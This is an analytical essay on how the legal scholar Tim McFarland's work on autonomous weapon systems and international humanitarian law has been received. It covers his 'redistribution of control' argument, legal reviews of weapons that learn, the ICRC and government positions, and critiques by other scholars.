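# How Tim McFarland's work on autonomous weapons has been received

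## What McFarland argues about autonomy, control and the law

Tim McFarland is an Australian legal scholar who writes about autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can carry out some or all of the steps in selecting and attacking targets without a person. He earned a degree in mechanical engineering and worked in information technology before turning to law, and his 2017 doctoral thesis at Melbourne Law School was on AWS. He then worked as a researcher at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, and the University of Queensland's staff profile, *Dr Tim McFarland*, lists him as a research fellow in its law school. He mainly argues that autonomy moves human control over a weapon to other people and to earlier moments, and that the existing law of war can govern the result.

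AWS need not be sophisticated. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines them by how a strike begins. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings such as heat, shape or speed trigger the strike when they match a general "target profile". Mines and the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles meet this definition. A remotely piloted drone does not, because a person picks the target and fires.

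### The rules that apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how parties to a war may fight. No IHL treaty mentions AWS, so the legal argument depends on general rules, most of which appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The principle of distinction requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The rules on precautions, in Article 57, require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would violate distinction or proportionality.

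These rules all concern attacks. A separate set concerns weapons themselves, and bans any weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit. Article 36 of the Protocol adds a duty of legal review, under which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The two sets of rules are easy to confuse. A soldier who shoots a prisoner with a rifle commits a crime, even though the rifle would pass any legal review. Much of what McFarland says about AWS depends on this distinction between the weapon and the attack.

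### Where control goes

McFarland set out his account of autonomy in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), an article in the ICRC's journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*. It went online in March 2016 in an issue dated 2015, and his later book cites it as 2015. He identifies five factors that will shape the legal consequences of these systems. The abstract gives their number but does not list them, and the notes, which document the technical side of the case, do not number them either. The notes do show fairly clearly what an engineer's view of autonomy contributes to the legal argument.

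McFarland starts from what engineers mean by "autonomy". One survey that he quotes treats a highly autonomous machine as one that people can neglect for a long time, and a report by a Pentagon advisory board calls such machines "self-governing" only within programmed boundaries. Neither definition implies a will or a mind. Autonomy also comes in degrees, which can differ between functions of the same machine. He cites a method that NASA engineers devised for choosing how much autonomy to give each function of a crewed spacecraft. A weapon might likewise steer itself but leave the firing to a person.

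McFarland next considers which functions the machine has taken over. Roboticists describe a loop of sensing, "thinking" and acting, and military writers describe a similar loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The human operator's job stays much the same if the machine only senses, but changes once software handles the deciding step. This change is harder to follow when machines learn from examples or work in networks or groups. McFarland calls learning from examples error-prone because real situations always differ somewhat from the training examples. In a network or group, behaviour comes from several machines at once.

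McFarland therefore contends that the systems which raise legal problems are those programmed to "make decisions" that the law regulates. A cargo helicopter that picks its own route makes many choices, but the rules on attacks have little to do with most of them. A weapon whose software determines whether a vehicle counts as a military target is making a decision that IHL assigns to people. He explains that a computer "decides" only in the sense that its program, not an operator's command, starts the action. Machines are not subjects of IHL, and he thinks there is only a remote possibility that they ever will be.

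If the machine cannot hold legal duties, the decision has to belong to some person. McFarland argues that control of the decision, and responsibility for it, pass from the people whom the law has traditionally treated as decision-makers to those who develop and deploy the system. This redistribution of control is the idea most closely associated with him.

McFarland's claim that a programmer's choices shape what the weapon later does is close to a plain fact about software. His claim that legal responsibility follows that control is less secure, because a court would need a rule that applies to the programmer. He and Tim McCormack had already examined in 2014 whether developers could be liable for war crimes. He ends the 2016 article by cautioning that there may be limits to how far IHL can appropriately regulate the altered relationship between soldiers and their weapons.

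### A missile-defence system, by hand and on automatic

Point-defence weapons, which detect and fire on incoming missiles or aircraft to protect a ship or a base, have been in service for decades. A simplified example is a warship gun with two modes. In manual mode, an operator watches the radar and fires the gun. In autonomous mode, the gun fires on anything that comes within a certain range, exceeds a certain speed and sends no friendly identification signal. The crew sets these rules in advance.

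| Decision | Manual version | Autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a missile | The operator judges each radar track as it appears | Developers write the target profile, months or years earlier |
| How fast and how close is too dangerous | The operator, seconds before firing, under standing orders | The commander and staff, when they set the limits before the patrol |
| Whether the area is safe for the weapon | The commander beforehand, and the operator throughout | The commander, on switching the mode on, for as long as it stays on |
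| Whether to fire at this object | The operator, at that moment | No person takes this decision separately; the software applies the earlier rules |
| Whether to stop | The operator, who can simply hold fire | A supervisor, if there is one and there is time |

Suppose that an airliner strays into range and the gun shoots it down. In the manual version, an investigator would start by asking what the operator's screen showed and whether the operator did everything feasible to check. In the autonomous version, the same questions would lead the investigator to ask who chose a speed limit that an airliner could exceed, whether the legal review tested the profile against civilian traffic, and why the commander switched the mode on near an air route. McFarland's point is that there are people to question in both cases.

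Readers tend to disagree with him about the fourth row, because there nobody looks at the particular object before the gun fires. He addressed this in *Autonomous control is human control*, a post for the ICRC's blog that followed a March 2018 roundtable in Melbourne. He writes that the choice is between a human decision made "live" during the attack and a decision process that humans defined earlier and encoded in software, and that using an AWS does not replace a human decision with a machine decision. He grants that the character of the decision may change. An operator might still choose individual targets, or might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave the choice of each target to the software.

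Missile defence suits this argument well. An anti-ship missile is a military target by its nature and will still be one in ten minutes, so a rule set in the morning is probably still sound in the afternoon. But soldiers get wounded and surrender, and the ICRC stresses that a person's legal status can change within seconds. It also reports that almost all AWS in present use have a human supervisor in real time. When targets are less stable or supervision is reduced, the person deciding in advance has to anticipate more, and the decision becomes less comparable to one made at the time of the attack.

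### A machine, or a stand-in for the soldier

In a July 2020 post on the Cambridge University Press blog, *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?*, McFarland (2020) offers an explanation for why people who agree on how a weapon works disagree about whether a human controls it. He describes two ways of seeing an autonomous weapon system (AWS). On the mechanistic view, an AWS is a computer-controlled weapon with a very capable control system that people designed, and it differs only in degree from weapons already in service. On the anthropomorphic view, it takes the place of the human operator, and the law should treat it as something closer to the decision-maker it displaces.

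The choice of view changes the legal question. Someone who holds the mechanistic view asks whether the state and its personnel can meet their obligations while using the ship's gun, as a lawyer would ask of any weapon. Someone who holds the anthropomorphic view asks whether the gun itself can comply with distinction and proportionality, as if it were a sailor under orders, and whether a machine may morally "make decisions" about killing. A gun fails the second test almost by definition, because it cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but it may well pass the first if the personnel do that weighing.

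The post presents the two views evenly and says only that regulation will struggle until states settle the matter. His other writing leaves little doubt about his own view. The ICRC post calls the heart of an AWS "just a computer running human-written software". States have discussed AWS under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014 and still disagree about what they are discussing. Their expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 covering its 2024–2026 sessions. A 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, is titled *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* and subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

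Machine learning is the hardest case for the mechanistic view. A reader of the ICRC post asked in the comments how the people who wrote the original software could still control a weapon that can learn. McFarland replied that developers would have to constrain in advance what the weapon could learn, and test the learning software like any other program, so that whatever it learned stayed within legal limits. He admitted that it was still unclear whether developers must foresee every change in behaviour or only keep behaviour within bounds, and whether each significant new behaviour needs a fresh legal review or reviewers should examine the learning process itself. The answers, he conceded, "could, as you say, change the debate". The claim that control has moved to the developer depends on the developer being able to guarantee those bounds, which is hard with a weapon that goes on learning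 in the field.

Another commenter asked what was "meaningful" about this indirect kind of control. Many supporters of a ban favour a standard of meaningful human control, which requires a person to exercise real control over each attack. McFarland reads the phrase more loosely, to cover every measure, human or technical, that keeps an operation within the commander's intent and the law. Such control "may or may not require" a person who watches and can intervene. He suggests that anyone who wants a human present for other reasons, such as the dignity of the people under attack, should argue for that as a separate requirement.

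### "No impenetrable barriers"

McFarland makes his full legal case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), which grew out of his thesis and reuses much of the 2016 article in its chapter on the technology. Separate chapters cover the law on weapons and the law on targeting, and the longest chapter, more than a quarter of the book, covers accountability. Courtney Westphal, who reviewed the book, quotes its main conclusion that IHL presents "no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of AWS.

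That sentence is narrower than it may seem, because McFarland restricts the inquiry in several ways. He discusses autonomy as an abstract capability and does not study any particular weapon in detail. He concentrates on wars between states, and on the functions of selecting and engaging targets. He assumes that the gun or missile attached to the control system is itself lawful, so a chemical weapon would still be unlawful if it were autonomous. He works with the law as it stood when he wrote, mainly Additional Protocol I, and where a rule is disputed he generally adopts the most widely accepted reading. His conclusion is therefore that general IHL contains no rule against autonomy as such. This conflicts less with the doubt at the end of the 2016 article than one might expect, because a body of law can fit a weapon badly without forbidding it.

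McFarland's book is "deliberately neutral" on whether states should develop AWS, a decision that he says must rest on far more than IHL. It also assumes that the war itself is lawful. McFarland (2021) discusses the law governing resort to force in *Autonomous Weapons and The Jus Ad Bellum*. According to the editors' summary, he concludes that AWS could do more harm than good for international peace.

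McFarland's later work explains why autonomous weapons can be compatible with IHL in general and still be unlawful in a particular use. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of an article from 2022, he acknowledges that IHL does not specify a type or degree of human intervention. But he infers that the people responsible for an attack must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they would normally bear. They therefore need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does as circumstances change. He treats how much is enough as a question of managing risk, partly because existing practice already tolerates some loss of control. For instance, not every missile can be guided in flight. The risks he lists as peculiar to AWS include the tendency of automated systems to fail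 outside the conditions their developers planned for, and "runaway failure" when no person can step in. Under this test, the ship's gun may be lawful on the open sea but unlawful beside a busy airport, even with the same software.

A more recent case is harder than the ship's gun. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. These were probably the first deaths of their kind. AI identified the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" inside the chosen area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that laws governing human decision-making do not capture this kind of warfare. On McFarland's account, the law did have a human decision to govern, because somebody chose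 the area and launched the swarm. The lawfulness of that decision would depend on whether the person had good grounds to rule out civilians and surrendering soldiers there for as long as the drones were searching, and could still act if those grounds no longer held.

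## Book reviews and citations by legal scholars

Courtney Westphal and Moiz Khan reviewed McFarland's 2020 book. A search for further reviews in law journals found none. The two reviewers describe the book similarly, but Westphal likes its narrow focus and Khan does not.

Westphal stresses McFarland's neutrality and his "no impenetrable barriers" conclusion. He praises the first chapter for setting clear boundaries, which should leave a reader with "no doubt" about what the book covers. He also thinks the book works well for readers who want to consult a single chapter.

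Khan is a research assistant at the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a think tank in Islamabad. In *Tim Mcfarland, Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Khan credits McFarland with a broad grasp of the technology and with avoiding "simplistic or dogmatic positions". But Khan objects that the book covers only international humanitarian law, and mainly Additional Protocol I, when the weapons also raise questions of strategy, politics and arms control. Khan also says the book leaves out the views of military strategists, policymakers and NGOs, and offers little practical guidance.

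McFarland would hardly dispute the point about scope, since he lists almost the same omitted subjects in his introduction and explains that there is "far too much material" for one volume. The complaint about practical guidance is harder to judge. According to the book's index, McFarland discusses autonomy at each step of a six-step targeting process, which a military lawyer could use. But his article on how far people must be able to intervene in an attack did not appear until 2022.

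Khan makes two factual claims about the book that matter more than these criticisms. One is that McFarland ends by recommending a moratorium on developing and using AWS until states enact a suitable legal framework. This is almost certainly wrong. McFarland's recommendations on regulation are on pages 177 to 180, but the index lists moratoria on pages 24, 89 and 109. He is probably reporting other people's proposals on pages 24 and 109, since page 24 is part of a history of the regulatory debate and the index also lists a 2018 European Parliament resolution on page 109. The index may have missed a passage, but recommending a moratorium would also contradict McFarland's statement in the introduction that he does not try to "prescribe a path of development", and Khan's own remark that the book takes no stance for or against the weapons.

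Khan also claims that McFarland defines AWS as weapons that "can select and engage targets without human intervention". This is closer, but it omits the word "further". The index puts McFarland's basic definition on the same page as the one in a US Defense Department directive. McFarland and Assaad (2023), in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, use the directive's wording, in which the weapon acts "without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has activated it. "Further" matters because McFarland's argument depends on the people who intervened earlier, by writing the target profile and switching the weapon on. Khan adds that McFarland identifies four levels of autonomy, from "human-in-the-loop" to "full autonomy". The index lists the "loop" scheme as one of several, next to a ten-level scale, and describes autonomy as continuous.

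### What other scholars take from him

At least three works by other scholars cite McFarland, and each uses his work differently. Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law at Newcastle University, rejects McFarland's view in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a commentary for the legal news site JURIST. Winter presents McFarland as an example of a "more permissive" attitude to human supervision. He quotes McFarland as finding no rules of IHL "which necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines", and places this view outside "the prevailing weight of scholarly and diplomatic opinion". Winter does not mention McFarland's most distinctive idea, the redistribution of control.

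The label "permissive" is partly fair. However, Winter also quotes McFarland as writing that AWS "may greatly reduce the need for…direct human intervention". In a summary of his 2022 article, McFarland writes that AWS may greatly reduce "the need for, or the possibility of, direct human intervention". He presents this as a complication, since a person who cannot intervene may be unable to meet a legal duty, though he adds that it need not make a violation more likely. If Winter is quoting the same sentence from the article, omitting "or the possibility of" makes McFarland sound more enthusiastic than he is.

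Winter and McFarland both want people to be able to intervene, but disagree about how much control they need. Winter cites a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, who found proposals ranging from an ability to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control "at all times". McFarland would vary the level of control with the risk. Winter prefers the stricter proposals, mainly because AI absorbs bias from its training data and its designers. A biased system might treat every man of military age as a combatant. This does not clearly support stricter control, because a supervisor who shares the designers' assumption would not catch the error. A better reason for supervision is that someone present can learn things about the situation that the designers could not have known.

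The other two citations are weaker evidence of McFarland's standing. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, a working paper from the University of Exeter, lists his book in the second footnote alongside four books from 2022 by other specialists. This suggests that the book has become standard reading on the subject, but not that Sari accepts any particular argument in it. Peretko, in *The Act of Killing*, cites McFarland and McCormack's 2014 article on the narrower question of whether developers can be liable for war crimes.

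Scholars who agree with McFarland are easier to find than scholars who cite him. Christopher Ford, a US Army lawyer, argued in 2017 that existing law is sufficient for most weapons that use autonomous technologies, and that the lawfulness of each depends on the system and how people use it. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford asks how a system can operate "without human involvement" if "all systems are programmed by humans", a question McFarland could easily have asked. But Ford does not name McFarland in his first 43 notes. He cites a 2013 paper by Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman for the view that current law is adequate. That paper appeared about three years before McFarland's article on autonomy, so scholars who hold this view did not necessarily get it from him.

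Winter pairs McFarland with Shin-Shin Hua of the University of Cambridge. In *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020), Hua urges lawyers to abandon "unthinking adherence" to the principle that more control is always better, so that armies can use the technology to reduce casualties. Hua is therefore arguing for the use of such weapons, which McFarland avoids doing in his book.

### Judgement at the time of attack

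Many lawyers think an attack requires a kind of judgement that nobody can supply in advance. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, an article in *International Law Studies*, devotes a part to this argument. Proportionality is probably the hardest case for McFarland, because the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage can both change quickly. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage while an enemy column is approaching it, and very little an hour after the column has crossed. A programmer knows neither the harm nor the advantage to expect. A commander could set a maximum number of civilian deaths beforehand, but the weapon would then be applying a limit chosen for a situation that may no longer exist.

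Dorsey (2025) raises a similar worry about AI systems that advise people on targets. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* argues that heavy reliance on computational models may displace the "contextual, qualitative judgement" that proportionality requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. The worry should be greater where the software itself applies the model and fires.

Distinction can also depend on context. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of a soldier who hears rustling in dense woodland and fires blindly into it. This is probably an indiscriminate attack, but probably not if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that wood. A sensor might pick up the same rustling in both cases, so a target profile based on the sound could not distinguish between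 them.

In McFarland's view, the commander who activates a weapon near the wood can consider the intelligence and exercises the judgement in making that decision. This works as long as the commander's information stays accurate. For cases where it does not, McFarland's 2022 article describes the responsible person's job as changing from operating the weapon to monitoring the attack for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely, and responding to them. McFarland therefore accepts that somebody may have to keep exercising judgement during an attack, but not that the person must judge every target separately.

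I think this is a good answer when the targets are similar, such as a column of tanks in a desert, but a weaker one in a town, where each strike may endanger different civilians.

 

McFarland also cites land mines as weapons that armies already use without direct supervision. They are an awkward precedent, since most states have joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, largely because these mines kill civilians.

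Buchan proposes dividing the judgement between reviewers and commanders. If tests show that an armed autonomous vehicle is accurate at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less so at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather, the reviewer can turn those results into a checklist, which the commander applies to the conditions of the day. This resembles McFarland's redistribution of control, since people make the important choices at different times. However, McFarland's name does not appear in the first 126 notes of Buchan's article.

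### Weapons that learn in use

A weapon that keeps learning after deployment is a problem for McFarland's argument because it may do things that its developers never chose and its commander could not foresee. Buchan calls this "emergent behaviour" and notes that some commentators regard such systems as "unpredictable by design". Opaque software makes the problem worse. A weapon might distinguish soldiers from civilians in every test, but if nobody can explain how, its success may be partly luck. The operator would then have lost control without anyone else clearly gaining it.

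McFarland had already conceded on the ICRC's blog that learning weapons might change the debate. He replied more fully in his 2023 article with Zena Assaad. They limit the problem to systems that learn during operations, since a system that stops learning before deployment no longer changes in this way. They also argue that a weapon can learn new methods while its goal stays fixed. For example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving one, but its task would be the same.

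The harder question is how a state could carry out the legal review that Article 36 requires. On a plain reading, reviewers would have to anticipate, before deployment, everything that might change the weapon's behaviour and confirm that each change would be lawful. McFarland and Assaad admit that this may be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. Many experts therefore favour periodic reviews in the field. But Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and a field review may come after the weapon has behaved in a new way in combat.

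McFarland and Assaad's solution is for each review to cover both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. If reviews took place every 30 days, for instance, reviewers would need to be confident on the first day about everything the weapon might learn by the thirtieth. Developers would probably have to restrict the weapon's learning to make that possible.

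Between reviews, the weapon could improve its methods only in ways that did not increase the risk of unlawful harm. It could not learn to fire at targets closer to civilians than the original reviewers had assumed, even if that would destroy more targets. Any learning that increased the risk to civilians or changed its type would require a new review by people. The University of Queensland lists another article by McFarland from the same year, and its title describes compliance with IHL as "a constrained legal optimisation problem".

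This reply works for weapons if developers can reliably limit what they learn. For other weapons, it largely concedes the objection and implies that a state bound by Article 36 could not properly approve them. That is stricter than Winter's label suggests. It may also be hard to separate a better method from a new risk. A gun that learns to aim ahead of a moving vehicle will also miss in different places, possibly hitting a crowded pavement.

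McFarland and Assaad also acknowledge practical difficulties. Reviewers may be unable to reach weapons in a combat zone, and each weapon may learn something different, so a large force could need very many reviews. Few states seem ready for such reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons at all.

Damian Copeland sets out a more elaborate system of review in *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, a thesis at the Australian National University. Copeland argues that traditional reviews are insufficient because they do not examine the rules on attacks in detail, and would add a "functional review" that checks each relevant function of the weapon against the applicable targeting rules. A system that selects targets, for example, would have to satisfy the rules on distinction as well as the general law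 on weapons. Reviewers would advise designers at the start, decide whether the weapon is lawful before its use in conflict, and monitor it during service. Copeland's book, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), presents the same approach.

McFarland and Copeland agree that a review must cover targeting law once software performs targeting functions. But neither the abstract of Copeland's thesis nor the library's description of the book mentions McFarland. The only citations that can be confirmed are by McFarland and Assaad, who cite two earlier articles that Copeland wrote with colleagues. The two men's work also appears together in the University of Queensland's *Research Papers*, a list from its group on law and future warfare, so they may have influenced each other in ways their citations don't show.

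Buchan opposes continuous review throughout a weapon's life, and cites an article by Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders as one of the works that support it. Buchan thinks a weapon needs another review only after a material change. Altering defensive cyber software so that it pursued attackers into their own networks would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. McFarland and Assaad take a position between the two. Like Buchan, they tie a new review to a legally significant change, but they want reviews scheduled in advance because the weapon may make that change by itself.

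Soldiers can create the same problem by modifying weapons quickly. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a post from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, reports that this caused significant discussion at a symposium in May 2025. Forces may need to alter an autonomous weapon rapidly when the enemy learns to deceive it, and the state is still legally required to review the alteration.

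## The Red Cross and governments

McFarland's clearest link to the ICRC is his 2016 article on autonomy, which appeared in the ICRC's journal. The ICRC also published his blog post on autonomous control. Neither means that the ICRC agrees with him, because outside authors write there under their own names. Even ICRC staff sometimes publish on this basis. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) presents the results of a joint project between the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Two of its four authors had represented the ICRC at a 2018 meeting on autonomy, yet it states that their views are not the official position of either organisation.

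Citations in the ICRC's papers on AWS would be better evidence of influence than publication in its journal.

### His name in the ICRC's papers

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports on an expert meeting held on 15 and 16 March 2016. Twenty states, including Australia, and 14 individual experts attended. McFarland wrote none of the 13 presentations selected for the report, but this is little evidence of how his work was received, because his article went online that same month and the speakers had hardly any time to read it.

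The meeting is more useful as evidence of what specialists already thought. One speaker warned against projecting human behaviour onto machines, and argued that the human role elsewhere in the targeting process also affects whether a weapon is lawful. Another described C-RAM, which protects military bases from rockets and mortar shells. That speaker said the commander still decides to attack, by choosing when to activate the system, overseeing it and switching it off if necessary. McFarland says much the same about weapons of this kind, but the same argument in official papers did not necessarily come from him.

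One example from the meeting is awkward for McFarland, who thinks a machine's choices about its route mostly have little to do with the rules on attacks. A speaker imagined a ground robot with strict limits on what it could target but complete freedom over how to get there. The robot might drive through a village and harm civilians on its way to a lawful target, so developers would have to restrict its route as well as its target.

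The first eight notes of the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) do not mention McFarland either, but they mostly cite UN documents and the ICRC's own statements rather than academic work. He is also not on its list of the outside experts who attended the 2018 meeting behind it.

McFarland's absence from the SIPRI report is slightly more significant. He is not among the workshop participants or the peer reviewers, and the first six notes do not mention him. In the fifth note, Boulanin and colleagues list proposals on human control from governments, campaign groups and individual researchers, including a post by Merel Ekelhof on the ICRC's blog but not McFarland's post there. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, where McFarland works, attended the workshop and reviewed the report. Liivoja may well have known McFarland's work, but that does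 not show that it affected the report.

### Why the ICRC wants new rules

The ICRC worries mainly that the person who activates an AWS does not know exactly what it will attack, when or where. Some loitering weapons, which wait in the air for a target, can be set to attack any radar that emits a particular radio signal. The person who launches one knows what kind of object it will hit, but may not know whether the radar it finds will be in an empty field or next to a clinic. This is a legal problem because IHL places duties on people, and those duties concern particular attacks. It is hard to weigh the civilian harm from a strike without knowing where it will happen.

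Better engineering would not entirely solve this. The ICRC distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular situation). The loitering weapon could hit the right kind of radar every time, and its user could still be unable to predict the harm. Opaque machine-learning software makes prediction even harder.

In its 2019 paper, the ICRC doubted that AWS could comply with IHL except in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". Most of the AWS then in service operated in roughly those conditions. An earlier SIPRI study had found 49 weapons that met the ICRC's definition. These weapons mainly protected ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, and crews mostly used the autonomous modes for limited periods. The ICRC also said that no AWS in use attacked people without human authorisation, but the drone swarm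 near Bakhmut suggests that this is no longer true.

Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of control. The first restricts the weapon itself, for example by limiting its targets, its operating time and the area it covers. The second restricts the surroundings, mainly by keeping civilians away. The third lets a person supervise the weapon and intervene. A commander might launch the loitering weapon for twenty minutes over an uninhabited stretch of desert, with an operator who could call it off. The controls are meant to give the user "reasonable certainty" about the effects of the attack and the ability to limit them. In 2021 the ICRC went further and recommended that states ban AWS whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and AWS that target people, and that they restrict the rest.

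The ICRC wants these limits in a treaty because agreement on general principles has not settled the details. In 2019 the CCW's expert group affirmed 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. That year it also said that the "type and degree" of human involvement needed further clarification. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from 18 November, the ICRC urges states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that ban advocates also use.

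The states party to the CCW have since moved closer to an agreement, though not necessarily a binding one. In 2023 they asked their expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of that work. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. They chose this word because some countries objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed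 the proposed approach, and that states need not adopt a treaty when the process ends in 2028. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". CCW decisions require consensus, so a few states can block a stronger text. The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but the resolution does not bind states. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the level of support there in 2026.

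### McFarland's answer to the ICRC

McFarland starts from the same premise as the ICRC. In his 2022 article in the *Journal of Conflict & Security Law*, he says that the burden of complying with IHL "rests with people" and that the law gives some duties specifically to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

In the SIPRI report, Boulanin and colleagues agree with McFarland that autonomy will never completely remove people from decisions. They are concerned that it puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between the decision to use force and its consequences. McFarland calls much the same change a redistribution of control and emphasises that somebody remains responsible, whereas the report's emphasis is on how little that person may know.

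In the 2022 article, McFarland distinguishes two aspects of control. One consists of the direct steps of operating a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling a trigger. The other is much broader and includes legal reviews, training, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets. He says that the dispute over AWS is mostly about the direct steps, and that the people responsible must keep a practical ability to meet their duties. A state with good training and a thorough review would probably still fail this test if its commanders could not respond when circumstances changed. The article is therefore hard to reconcile with an easy reading of his earlier work, in which the broader kind of control is enough and a programmer's choices years ago could count as all the control the law needs.

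McFarland's two conditions for intervention, enough information and enough ability to affect the weapon, resemble the ICRC's conditions for supervision. The ICRC says that an operator must be aware of the situation and have the means and enough time to intervene. But it warns that supervision often works badly. Operators may trust the machine too readily or lose track of what is happening, and working through a machine may weaken their sense of moral responsibility. McFarland's list of risks peculiar to AWS mostly covers ways the machine might fail, which is a weakness in his account because he relies on people to notice when an attack is going wrong.

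They also disagree about whether supervision is always necessary. The ICRC calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate the weapon "absolute minimum requirements". McFarland would let the requirement vary with the risk. If the loitering weapon in the desert had no radio link, McFarland could still accept its use provided the commander had good reason to expect no civilians there for those twenty minutes, but the ICRC's minimum would rule it out.

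Their disagreement about new law is partly separate from this. McFarland derives his limits from existing IHL, and they can be strict. But his test depends on what counts as an unacceptable risk of a violation, and IHL gives no figure. Two states could apply the test in good faith to the same weapon, and one might allow it to search a suburb for an hour while the other refused to use it there at all. A treaty could settle some of these cases, which is probably the best reason for one, even if McFarland is right about the existing law. He could reply that a fixed rule can cause problems too, since a time limit that is sensible in a suburb could leave a warship without missile defences when the crew needs them.

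Boulanin and colleagues recommend that states clarify where IHL already limits AWS and where new rules are needed. McFarland's work is relevant to the first task, as is the new CCW process, whose president said it should work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate instead.

### Australia's "system of control"

The Australian government helped to fund the research for the 2022 article with money from its Next Generation Technologies Fund, provided through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. McFarland states that the views are his own and not necessarily the government's. The funding shows that people in Australian defence research thought the question worth studying, but not that the government adopted his answer. It is also a reason for some caution, because a military that wants autonomous systems would find it convenient if existing law were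 adequate. However, McFarland had published his main idea by 2016, and his argument in the 2022 article would limit what a military may do.

Australia's position sounds similar to McFarland's. In March 2019 it submitted *Australia's system of control and applications for autonomous weapon systems* to the CCW talks. The paper concerns control over the whole life of a weapon. Three years later, McFarland wrote that the person responsible for an AWS must ensure that its operation is consistent with "the State's overall system of control".

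McFarland may have taken the phrase from the Australian government, whose paper came first, but he does not attribute it to anyone in his summary of the 2022 article. His 2016 article already contained the idea that people control a weapon through earlier decisions, so influence could have run in either direction, though no link is documented. Australia was also not the only government thinking along these lines, as Britain had submitted a paper on human control over weapon development and targeting in August 2018. Armed forces have long controlled weapons through purchasing, training and orders, and anyone describing that practice would probably produce a similar list.

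One of the 2019 guiding principles calls for accountability for "developing, deploying and using" new weapons within a responsible chain of human command. McFarland likewise assigns responsibility to those who develop and deploy a system, but governments could have reached this wording without reading him.

A government might cite its system of control as proof that it already has enough control over autonomous weapons. McFarland's 2022 article only partly supports that claim, because reviews and training alone probably would not meet his test for intervention.

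## Human Rights Watch, the campaign for a ban and the dispute over accountability

Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots coalition. One of its main arguments for a ban is that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person is legally responsible. McFarland has worked on the same problem since 2014. He and Human Rights Watch have mostly not addressed each other's arguments, although they agree about more of the law than their conclusions suggest.

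### Two works called "Mind the Gap"

In *Mind the Gap* (2014), McFarland and McCormack ask whether the developers of AWS can be liable for war crimes. The article appeared in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. In April 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a report on accountability with the same main title. None of the report's 111 notes cites McFarland. The shared title is probably a coincidence, since "mind the gap" is a stock phrase and both works are about a gap.

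The report cites several of its opponents in its notes, including Michael Schmitt, who pointed out that not every battlefield contains civilians. The omission is therefore more likely to be because the report focuses mainly on commanders and operators, whereas McFarland and McCormack wrote about problems largely specific to developers. The report covers the direct criminal responsibility of programmers and manufacturers in a footnote, with the comment that "the analysis is the same".

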